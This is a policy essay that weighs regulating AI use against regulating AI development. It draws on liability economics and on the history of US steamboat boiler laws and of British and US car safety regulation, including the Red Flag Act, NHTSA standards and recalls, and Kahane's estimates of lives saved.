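# Regulating Use or Development: What the Safety Rules for Cars, Aircraft and Nuclear Power Suggest for AI

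## What does it mean to regulate the use of a technology rather than its development?

Governments can act to limit a technology's harms at several points: while a firm is designing a product, when the firm puts it on sale, when someone sets out to operate it, or after someone has been harmed. Which point to choose has become a central dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) policy, and one side relies on a claim about history. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Matt Perault (2025) claims that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made." His examples are computers, hammers and the internet. No single law governs how firms build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The law punishes an assault with a hammer and has no special regime for hammer-makers.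 The protocols behind websites and email also carried no regulatory duties, though websites and users were still liable if they broke the law. Perault wants lawmakers to treat AI the same way.

The essay formally represents only its author's views, but the firm made the same argument under its own name in its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan, where it wrote that the United States had taken this approach for decades. The firm also has a financial interest in the outcome. It holds stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral AI, all of which build AI models, according to *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion*. Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026) put its new AI infrastructure fund at $1.7 billion. The firm is open about this interest. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime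 for AI* argues that funds lasting 10 to 20 years give an investor good reason to want safe practices, since a public backlash would destroy the value of what it owns. That may well be right, and the firm's interest does not make its claim about the past false, but it is a reason to check the claim against more technologies than computers and hammers.

The firm's detailed proposals are also less absolute than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists "Punish harmful uses of AI" first, but it also suggests that Congress make developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers and what uses they intend for it. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, the firm's speakers argue for focusing on harmful uses until people better understand what risks AI adds to existing ones, which leaves room to revisit the question.

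### Four meanings of "unintended use"

Much of the appeal of regulating use comes from the idea that toolmakers should not be held responsible for uses they never intended. But people apply this idea to quite different events.

Sometimes a technology fails while people are using it as its maker intended, as when a steamboat's boiler bursts on a scheduled run with a competent crew aboard. In other cases nothing fails, but ordinary use still causes harm at a predictable rate. No carmaker intends collisions and hardly any driver wants one, but a country with millions of cars will have some every day. Misuse occurs when the user departs from the instructions or from common prudence, for example by taking three times the prescribed dose of a sleeping pill. Diversion is the deliberate use of a civilian technology for a harmful purpose, such as a government extracting plutonium from a civilian reactor's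 spent fuel to build a bomb.

Misuse and diversion can look alike from the outside. What separates them is the aim. The patient wants to sleep, and a clearer label or a smaller packet might be enough to prevent the overdose. The government wants the bomb, so a warning is useless and a prohibition works only if somebody can detect the breach and make it costly. Boiler failures and collisions call for different remedies again, because there may be no wrongdoer to punish at all. (Courts have their own tests for how far a maker must foresee what buyers will do.)

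The same distinctions matter for AI. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, borrows from accident law the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This suggests that the companies that build and deploy a model should be responsible for unpredictable failures, such as a chatbot confidently stating falsehoods, while the user may be responsible for intentional misuse. But the principle gives little guidance in another of the primer's examples, in which a user follows plausible but false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the service could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have asked a doctor.

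### Five kinds of rule on one car

A rule can apply to a technology at any of five points. The table shows them for a new car, from the test track to the open road, with example rules in the right-hand column.

| Kind of rule | What it governs | On the car |
|---|---|---|
| Development rule | Building or testing a technology before it reaches users | The firm needs a permit before it takes a prototype off the test track and into ordinary traffic |
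| Company rule | Firms of a certain kind, whatever they make | Any firm that builds more than a set number of cars a year must run a safety office and report suspected defects |
| Product rule | The properties of the finished product, before or after sale | Every car must have seat belts that hold under a given load |
| Operator rule | Who may run the technology, and with what training or licence | The driver must pass a test |
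| Use rule | What people may do with the technology once they have it | The driver must keep to the speed limit |

Product rules that require the same property can differ considerably in how much they burden the manufacturer. Under pre-market approval, a public authority must agree before the manufacturer may sell a car. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the car meets the standard and starts selling it, and the authority checks afterwards.

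Company rules are the least familiar of the five to most people outside finance. They are common in American banking and insurance, where risky products change faster than a regulator can describe them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to this precedent and propose the same kind of rules for frontier AI firms, those that build the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. They distinguish what brings a company under a rule from what the rule requires. A company covered because of its spending might have to guard against sabotage by its own staff, a duty that isn't tied to any particular product or use.

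Perault's contrast between use and development has no obvious place for product rules or operator rules, which are a large part of what people ordinarily mean by safety regulation. A driving licence is close to a rule on use, but it binds people before they have done anything with a car. The seat-belt standard is harder to place, because it constrains how firms make cars but leaves them free to design and test the belts as they like. If product rules count as rules on how a technology is made, the seat-belt standard alone is a counterexample to the generalisation. If they count as rules on use, the generalisation is easier to defend, but it no longer supports the conclusion a16z draws from it, because a law could then dictate an AI model's properties and still count as regulating use. A good part of the disagreement about what history shows is therefore about how to classify product rules.

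Conversely, a rule that appears to regulate use can also regulate development. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of AI bills in US states, describes a statute against fraud that also makes a model's developers liable for frauds their customers commit. Although the statute reads like a rule on conduct, in practice it forces developers to change what they build. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that even a rule aimed directly at users can burden developers by making the technology more expensive to adopt.

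### The vocabulary of AI

Applying the five kinds of rule to AI requires a few terms. A *model* is the core software, a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training on large amounts of data has adjusted so that the software produces text, images or predictions. A *system* is the whole product built around one or more models, including the interface, data feeds and safeguards. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use, as when a hospital offers patients a chatbot built on another company's model. One firm can do both. LawAI gives the example of Google, which develops the Gemini model, deploys it in an application, and also supplies data and rents out computing power. A model is *general-purpose* if it can do many tasks that nobody specified in advance, unlike a program that only processes insurance claims. Its developer therefore cannot list its uses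 the way a drug company lists the conditions a pill treats. A developer who releases *open weights* publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies, which limits the effect of any later order to the developer.

These terms carry over from cars to AI fairly directly. A duty to report a large training run in advance would be a development rule, a required level of reliability in the finished model would be a product rule, and a ban on using a chatbot to defraud people would be a use rule. A requirement to train hospital staff who rely on a chatbot would be an operator rule.

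### Rules before harm and liability after it

Rules differ in when they apply as well as in whom they bind. All five kinds of rule in the table apply before harm occurs. A speed limit, for example, regulates use, and the police can fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody. Liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured, applies afterwards, through the courts, and it can cover development, as when a carmaker pays damages for a badly designed fuel tank. The question of when a rule applies is often confused with the question of whom it binds. a16z's guide to liability, for example, opposes audits and impact assessments for developers partly on the ground that enforcement after the fact is the norm in most areas of US law.

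Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the classic economic comparison of liability and regulation. It identifies four conditions that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models the case where liability works perfectly. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society, *x\**, minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected cost is also *x* + *p(x)h* and it chooses *x\** without regulation. Under negligence, the more common rule,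 the firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires *x\**, the firm again chooses *x\**, because less care would expose it to damages and more would add expense without reducing its liability.

Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still occur, so the rule gives it no reason to do less of the activity. Shavell notes that the same problem arises with any behaviour that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. Ordinary negligence suits may therefore do little to discipline how companies develop a technology.

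The four conditions describe how reality departs from this model. On knowledge, liability has the advantage where firms understand their own risks better than any public authority could, because it lets them choose the precautions. A regulator who misjudges the risk will demand too much care or too little. AI developers know more about their models than governments do, which seems to favour liability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the size and nature of frontier risks are uncertain for everyone, and that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to produce the missing knowledge.

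Ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 million would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm. But the company can lose only its $10 million, so the precaution is worth about $50,000 to it, and it does not take the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in young companies that sell automated legal help, which can serve thousands of customers cheaply but could not cover even a fraction of the losses from one systematic error.

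The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the incentive in a similar way. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If courts hold only one injurer in four liable, damages have to be four times the harm to keep the incentive intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms from AI are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. According to the report, it is still unclear whether courts can cope with this.

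Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because an authority must check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012) concludes that this gives the negligence rule an inherent cost advantage. Once there is a case, however, liability is expensive. Several estimates put administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that victims receive about half the money in US injury suits, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the government's scheme for vaccine injuries.

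Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had, broadly speaking, chosen sensibly in leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. He argued from the typical features of each activity and did not measure whether any given rule saved lives. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), assumes that the regulator knows too little about the risk and that injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Under these conditions, each method falls short on its own, and using both is generally better. Driving is already governed by both. A motorist needs a licence and must obey the speed limit, and one who does both but carelessly hits a pedestrian still owes damages.

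## What did steamboat explosions teach the first safety regulators?

Long before the car, the US Congress tried a similar mixture of regulation and liability on steamboats. By 1835 the boats on the Mississippi and its tributaries were carrying passengers more than 250 million miles a year. Most had high-pressure engines, whose boilers sometimes burst. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed safety laws, but according to Mashaw (2008), a history of early federal administration, those laws either required little or could not be applied to boats that crossed state lines, as most did. Congress passed its own statutes in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The 1838 statute was the first federal safety regulation of any kind.

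A typical river boiler was a long iron cylinder with flues, tubes that carried hot gas from the furnace, running through the water inside. If the water fell too low to cover the flues, the fire heated the bare iron until it gave way, which could happen without any surge in pressure. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the boat's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire burning to save time. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

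Few people on the rivers understood this. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute's team burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water turned into hydrogen and exploded. Its report came out in only 500 copies, apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal.

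### 1838: inspection without a standard

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, a steamboat built for speed, exploded just after she left the dock at Cincinnati. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review, counts about 150 dead and missing out of perhaps 260 to 280 passengers. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors. The first federal Act on steamboat safety followed on 7 July. The explosion pushed the House to act, but the Senate had already passed a bill, and an 1838 writer quoted by Brockmann also cited the loss of the steamers *Home* and *Pulaski* in demanding legislation.

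Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), an owner needed a certificate that the hull and boilers were sound before the boat could get a licence. This was a product rule with approval in advance, but Congress specified no test, so inspectors gave only their opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the owner of each boat paid them five dollars to inspect it. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they weren't fraudulent, and say even a thorough look at a boiler was essentially useless without a pressure test.

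The Act also had an operator rule and some use rules. Owners had to hire experienced and skilful engineers, though nobody examined them. Boats had to show lights at night, and the master had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. Opening the valve lowered the pressure but put no water back in the boiler, and low water was the main danger at the dock.

Much of the deterrence was meant to come from penalties and lawsuits after an accident. A crew member whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a suit for damages, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because of attitudes to lawsuits at the time and partly because the typical owner had too little money to pay, another instance of the judgment-proof problem.

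### 1852: pressure limits, licences and stamped iron

On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson while racing a rival, and at least 70 of her roughly 500 passengers died. A much longer steamboat law was approved 33 days later. Lindsey calls the disaster an explosion and presents the law as a hasty response to it. But the law's most detailed provisions concern boilers, and Congress already had reason enough to regulate those. The reference entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months.

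The 1852 Act replaced the inspector's opinion with numerical limits. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits in this test instead of exploding. The feed system had to keep water at least four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving, which dealt with the problem the 1838 valve rule had not addressed. The Act also put inspectors on government salaries.

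Congress also regulated how boilers were made, which is the closest the Act comes to a development rule. Every iron plate had to be stamped with its quality and its manufacturer's name, and anyone who built a passenger steamer's boiler from unstamped iron forfeited $500.

Engineers and pilots now had to satisfy a board of inspectors and renew their licences each year. Some engineers had previously served apprenticeships as short as three months. Many steamboat owners supported licensing, perhaps because it shifted some of the cost of selecting and training engineers away from them.

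The 1852 Act regulated licensed crews more strictly than Lindsey suggests. Lindsey writes that they could run their boats essentially as they liked, apart from the pressure limit and a ban on tampering with safety equipment. But the Act also restricted gunpowder, turpentine and other dangerous cargo, fined crews who let the boiler water run low, and had supervising inspectors write rules for boats passing each other. If a river pilot thought it unsafe to continue in fog or darkness and the master went on anyway, the master and owners were liable to passengers for any resulting injury, however careful they had been. On long voyages, the inspectors' certificate also capped the number of passengers (on some routes, only of deck passengers), and the owners or master forfeited the fare plus ten dollars for each person over the limit. Congress therefore began regulating overloading 19 years before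 the 1871 Act, which Lindsey credits with introducing passenger limits.

Lindsey is right that the Act contained no ban on racing, but it is unclear how much this mattered. Langlois and colleagues call racing a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of boiler explosions, and the concentration of explosions at docks supports their doubt. Congress did make it a crime to load down a safety valve to build up more steam, which is how a racing crew would endanger a boiler. Offenders faced up to 18 months in prison, and inspectors could put one valve entirely out of the crew's reach.

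### The *Sultana* and the 1871 Act

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. An estimated 1,700 or more died. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch the boat's boiler without a more extensive repair, but he gave in to the crew. The contracting system for moving the soldiers was corrupt and rewarded overloading. Rules on boilers and passenger numbers had existed for 12 years, so the disaster mainly showed that enforcement was weak.

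Congress passed an *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* in 1866 and the *Act to provide for the better Security of Life* in 1871. The usual account of three statutes omits the 1866 Act. Lindsey treats 1871 as the start of central oversight, but Mashaw finds it already in the 1852 Act, which set up a board of supervising inspectors with power to make rules, grant licences and decide disputes. The 1871 Act kept those inspectors, added a supervising inspector-general to the board, and gave the board's rules the force of law once the Treasury approved them. It also extended inspection and licensing beyond passenger boats to steam vessels generally.

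The main provisions of the three Acts sort as follows.

| Kind of rule | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Certificate of soundness, with no set test; lifeboats at sea and on the large lakes | Yearly pressure test, pressure limit, stamped iron, water supply, a life preserver or float for every passenger | Similar boiler tests; tamper-proof recorders of excess steam pressure |
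| Operator rule | Experienced engineers, with no examination | Yearly licences for engineers and pilots | Licences for captains and chief mates too; a full crew on passenger boats |
| Use rule | Open safety valve when stopped; lights at night | Limits on cargo, pressure and low water; passing rules; passenger caps on long voyages | Night watchmen; fines for overcrowding the deck; a longer list of dangerous cargo |
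| After an accident | Manslaughter charge; explosion as evidence of negligence | Damages for breaches of the Act and for known defects | Damages for harm from defects the owner had refused to repair |

None of the provisions in the table is a company rule.

### Did the laws save lives?

The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described an unregulated industry that failed until the government took charge. Langlois and colleagues tested this account by using directories of lost vessels to count boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, then dividing by estimated person-miles (one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Averaging their yearly figures gives about 0.27 deaths per million person-miles for 1825–37, 0.09 for 1839–52 and 0.03 for 1853–60.

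The rate fell after 1838, but it had been falling since the 1820s, and once the study allows for that trend, the 1838 Act has no detectable effect. The study's main estimates imply that the 1852 Act led to about 65 per cent fewer explosions and 83 per cent fewer deaths per person-mile, after allowing for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. There were five explosions in 1853, compared with about 22 predicted from the earlier pattern. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to six explosions compared with about ten predicted. The effect disappeared when the study tested 1848 and 1850 as false start dates for the law, which makes it less likely that the estimates merely reflect an older improvement.

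A contemporary letter in Scientific American, *The New Steamboat Law*, reported that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, whereas more than 500 people had been killed in the same months of 1852. The writer had helped get the Act passed, so he was not a neutral witness, and his comparison may include accidents other than explosions. The figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues work out to about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in 1852 and ten in 1853.

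The improvement may have other explanations. In the years just before the Act, many boats adopted the "doctor" pump, which fed the boiler even while the boat stood at the dock. Clear glass water gauges became practical around 1850. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute study, this time in 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their model doesn't measure research, so this is conjecture. They also describe steady improvement before 1852, which fits the record of explosions better than that of deaths, because the average death rate was somewhat higher in 1846–52 than in 1839–45.

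The data also have plainer faults. The study is a first draft, and it gives identical passenger mileage for 1828 and 1830, although tonnage grew by more than a quarter between those years. Two of its tables give conflicting figures for explosions in 1854 and 1856. It covers only boiler explosions on the western rivers, so it leaves out the *Henry Clay*, which burned on the Hudson. Because it stops in 1860, it can't measure the effect of the 1871 Act or count the *Sultana*, which killed nearly three times as many people as all the explosions it records for 1853–60 combined. The 1852 Act probably reduced explosions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

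### From boilers to AI

Lindsey concludes from the steamboat Acts that AI regulation must cover development, deployment and use together. This is partly why Lindsey criticises SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Lindsey also calls for precise technical rules and a central regulator.

The sequence of statutes supports the first conclusion less than Lindsey suggests. Congress regulated the boat, the crew and the voyage from the start, and the 1838 Act still had no measurable effect, though Lindsey concedes in a footnote that it may have met its modest aim of making passengers "better" protected. In 1852 Congress mainly improved the quality of the rules. They now included a pressure test with a numerical standard, examinations for the crew, and inspectors who no longer depended on a five-dollar fee from the owner. These changes took effect within months of each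 other, so the statistics can't separate their effects. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the pressure test, which is a product rule, but they did not test its effect separately from the rest.

A better argument for Lindsey's view is that the provisions worked together. The ban on excess pressure was a use rule, and an inspector on shore could not see a crew break it in the middle of a river. The locked valve made the rule harder to break, and the recorders that Congress required in 1871 left evidence when a crew broke it. These design rules made the use rule enforceable, and design rules could do the same for AI systems whose users are hard to watch.

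"Development" also means something different for steamboats and for AI. Congress told boilermakers what iron to use, which fits poorly with Perault's claim that governments regulate how people use a technology, not how firms make it. But nobody needed federal permission to design an engine or experiment with one, and most of the rules applied to boats in service. A duty attached to training an AI model would apply at an earlier stage than almost anything in the steamboat Acts, so they are a weak precedent for it, and they are only one case from one country.

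Lindsey's call for technical precision has firmer support, though the timing matters. Congress could set a useful pressure test in 1852 partly because it had paid for experiments on boilers two decades earlier. In 1832, with those experiments still under way, a House committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how steamboats should be built. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the main job of AI regulation, for now, is to produce missing knowledge. The 1852 Act also served this purpose by requiring the supervising inspectors to collect evidence from engineers and other practical people on why boilers exploded, and the Treasury to report the findings to Congress with proposals for further rules.

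## Why did car safety law turn from drivers to vehicles?

Britain's early rules for steam engines on the road dealt mostly with how people drove. Under the Locomotive Act of 1865, every self-propelled road vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag by day or a red lamp by night. The Act limited speed to four miles an hour on the open road and two in any city, town or village, according to the clause reprinted in Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*. Parliament wrote the law with traction engines in mind, some of which weighed 12 tons or more, but it also applied to the light motor cars that arrived in the 1890s.

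The "Red Flag Act" has since become a stock warning against regulating a new technology too early. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015) quotes a writer who thought it "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for more than a quarter of a century. The evidence for such a large effect is weak. Karl Benz built his first petrol car in the mid-1880s, so there were no petrol cars to hold back for about 20 of the Act's 31 years, though it may have discouraged work on lighter steam carriages. *The Horseless Carriage* (Worcester People and Places, 2023), a local history, blames a Parliament full of horse-loving landowners, but also points to Britain's successful railways and cheap coal.

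Parliament also relaxed the rules sooner than is usually claimed. An Act of 1878 cut the distance an attendant had to walk ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards and let local authorities decide whether to require a flag. The Act set no minimum size for the flag, and the English agent for Benz infuriated the police by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023). In 1896 Parliament dropped the attendant requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out that the London to Brighton run that November marked the start of the new Act, not the end of the Red Flag Act as many historians have written. By 1913 Britain was making more motor vehicles than Germany. The law probably did keep cars off British roads for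 about ten years, but that is much less harm than it is usually blamed for.

The kind of rule matters as much to the argument about AI as the size of the damage. The flag and the speed limits were use rules, and the crew of three was an operator rule. British engineers could design whatever engine they liked, but a buyer could do little with it on a public road. The best-known example of a law that stifled a new technology is therefore mainly a law on use, which counts against the idea that use rules are the light-touch option.

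### Blaming the driver

American states and cities also started by regulating drivers. Peter Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015), a history of US traffic safety, divides the twentieth century into periods according to what people thought the problem was. Early in the century, the public largely blamed motorists for killing pedestrians, and cities tried to slow cars down. From the 1920s, motoring clubs, manufacturers and traffic engineers promoted a different approach, which Norton calls "control". They held that fast driving was acceptable if engineers built better roads, schools taught children to stay out of the way and the police dealt with a reckless minority.

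The law relied on operator rules and use rules. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, convened a national conference that led to a model traffic code for the states. Driving licences spread slowly, and South Dakota became the last state to require them in 1954. This approach suited manufacturers, because if "the nut behind the wheel" caused accidents, there was no need to regulate the car. Some early state rules did cover equipment such as headlamps, and these often relied on standards that engineers had written, according to *Moving Violations*, Lee Vinsel's (2019) history of American car regulation.

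Under the control approach, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, without any federal safety standards for new cars. But the rate stopped falling in the early 1960s. Americans were driving more each year, and annual deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1960 to more than 50,000 in 1966.

### Injury as a matter of energy

By then a small group of researchers had begun to ask why people died in crashes, as well as why cars crashed. William Haddon, a public health physician, treated injury as the result of energy reaching the body faster than tissue can withstand. In a crash the car stops first, and the occupants keep moving until something stops them. Their average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the speed at impact and *d* is the distance over which the body comes to rest. An unbelted driver who hits a rigid steering column at 30 miles an hour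 and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end stretch the stop to 60 centimetres, the figure falls to about 15, even if the driver made the same mistake.

Haddon later set out the options in a grid, with the person, the vehicle and the surroundings on one axis and the periods before, during and after the crash on the other. Driver training is in one of the nine boxes, while padding, door locks and ambulances are in others and work even if drivers don't improve.

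Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on traffic safety for the governor of New York and later became a senator, took this view into politics with a 1959 article, *Epidemic on the Highways*. He argued that governments were trying to correct millions of drivers while neglecting the design of the cars that injured them. Moynihan later employed a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, whose *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in the autumn of 1965. Nader's most famous target was the rear suspension of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. The blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* recounts that the company hired private detectives to find damaging material on Nader, and that its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. The publicity helped the book and the legislation more than the evidence against the Corvair justified, since government tests in 1972 found the early Corvair no more likely to roll over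 than comparable cars of its time.

President Johnson signed two laws on 9 September 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set standards for new vehicles. The Highway Safety Act threatened states with the loss of some road funding unless they ran programmes on licensing, driver education, alcohol and road design. Congress therefore added rules on vehicles without replacing the rules on drivers. Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A federal appeals court similarly held in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) that makers must design for foreseeable collisions.

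### Standards, self-certification and recalls

Federal vehicle standards regulate the product. The statute requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so most describe a test and a result. The crash protection standard, for example, involves driving a car with instrumented dummies into a barrier and measuring the forces on the dummies. The manufacturer chooses how to pass, and nobody needs NHTSA's permission to design a car or run a prototype on a private track.

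To sell a finished car, a manufacturer only has to certify the car itself and record this on a label fixed to the car. NHTSA may then buy cars from dealers and test them. Tesla certified that even its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to a car without those controls.

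The European Union requires pre-market approval instead. An authority in one member state checks a type of car against the rules, using tests by a designated laboratory, and the approval then holds across the Union. The manufacturer must also show that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type. Even under this system, it doesn't need a licence to develop a car. Approval tests can be cheated, and Volkswagen got diesel cars through European approval with software that detected the emissions test. After that scandal broke in 2015, the EU strengthened its checks on cars already on the market. National death rates are weak evidence of which system is better, because speeds, roads and drinking habits also differ between countries.

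American law also regulates manufacturers through recalls. A car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect, and a manufacturer that finds one must report it and recall the cars. Since 1974 it has also had to repair them for free. NHTSA can open investigations on its own initiative, including into hazards that no standard was written to address. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the problem looks serious.

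Congress expected NHTSA to improve car safety mainly by setting standards. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that from the mid-1970s the agency had largely turned from setting standards to pursuing recalls. They mainly blame the way courts reviewed standards and recalls. To defend a new standard, NHTSA had to satisfy judges that it was practicable, measurable and likely to improve safety, often before the technology was in wide use. In 1972 an appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection partly because its specification for the test dummy was not objective enough. Defending a recall required little more than evidence that a part had failed in a significant number of cars, which is close to an ordinary dispute about faulty goods.

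Recalls were also politically easier than new rules. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA's rules led manufacturers to fit most new cars with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned any such requirement within months. Recalls give owners free repairs, so they don't anger voters in the same way. Mashaw and Harfst thought the shift to recalls hurt safety, because mechanical defects cause only a small share of crashes, while a better belt or door lock helps in a crash whatever its cause.

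### What the death rates can show

The long fall in deaths per mile does not prove that the 1966 Acts worked, because it began decades before them. The overall rate fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1921 and 1960 and by about 3 per cent a year over the next half-century. Showing that vehicle design lowered the rate requires separating its effect from that of everything else that changed.

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, the NHTSA statistician Kahane (2015) made the most detailed estimate of how many more people would have died without the safety equipment in their vehicles. Kahane combined the federal record of fatal crashes with the agency's evaluations of individual devices, which compared the crash records of vehicles built just before and just after each device was introduced. The effects multiply, because each device reduces the risk that remains after the others.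 An energy-absorbing steering column cuts the risk by 12.1 per cent, so it would have saved 121 out of 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions in cars of 1960 design. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining risk by 42 per cent and would have saved another 369, leaving 510 deaths.

This adds up to 613,501 lives saved across all vehicles from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. Kahane also split the fall in occupant deaths per mile into a part due to vehicles and a part due to everything else, such as roads, medicine and the age of drivers. The table sets both parts at 100 in 1960, and multiplying them gives the overall rate.

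| Index (1960 = 100) | 1983 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant deaths per mile | about 44 | 19 |
| Risk due to the vehicle, including belt use | 87 | 44 |
| Everything else | 51 | 43 |

Vehicles and all other factors contributed about equally to the improvement in safety over the whole period, but at different times. Most of the early improvement came from the other factors. Between 1965 and 1975, the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and the country finished many of its interstate highways. New equipment improves safety slowly because old cars stay on the road, and the vehicle index was still above 90 in 1975. Vehicles and belt use account for most of the improvement after 1983.

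Kahane's total measures the effect of safety equipment, whether or not the law required it. It includes belts that some buyers chose in the early 1960s, equipment that makers installed before a standard required it, and later improvements that no standard required. Some of the remaining equipment would have come into use even without the standards. The estimates also come from the agency responsible for the standards, although others can check the method, and several devices in the review have no estimated effect on deaths.

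Vehicle and driver are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because the gains from seat belts needed both a product rule and a use rule. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, belts account for more than 330,000 of the lives saved, over half the total. Federal rules put belts into new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore them. Kahane finds just one abrupt improvement in the vehicle index, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws made millions of people use belts that had been in their cars for years. By 2012 belt use had reached 86 per cent.

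The product rule helped bring about the use rule. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws by 1989. Carmakers then lobbied for belt laws. Too few of the new laws met her conditions, so the requirement stayed in place alongside them. Airbags became compulsory in all new passenger cars from the 1998 model year.

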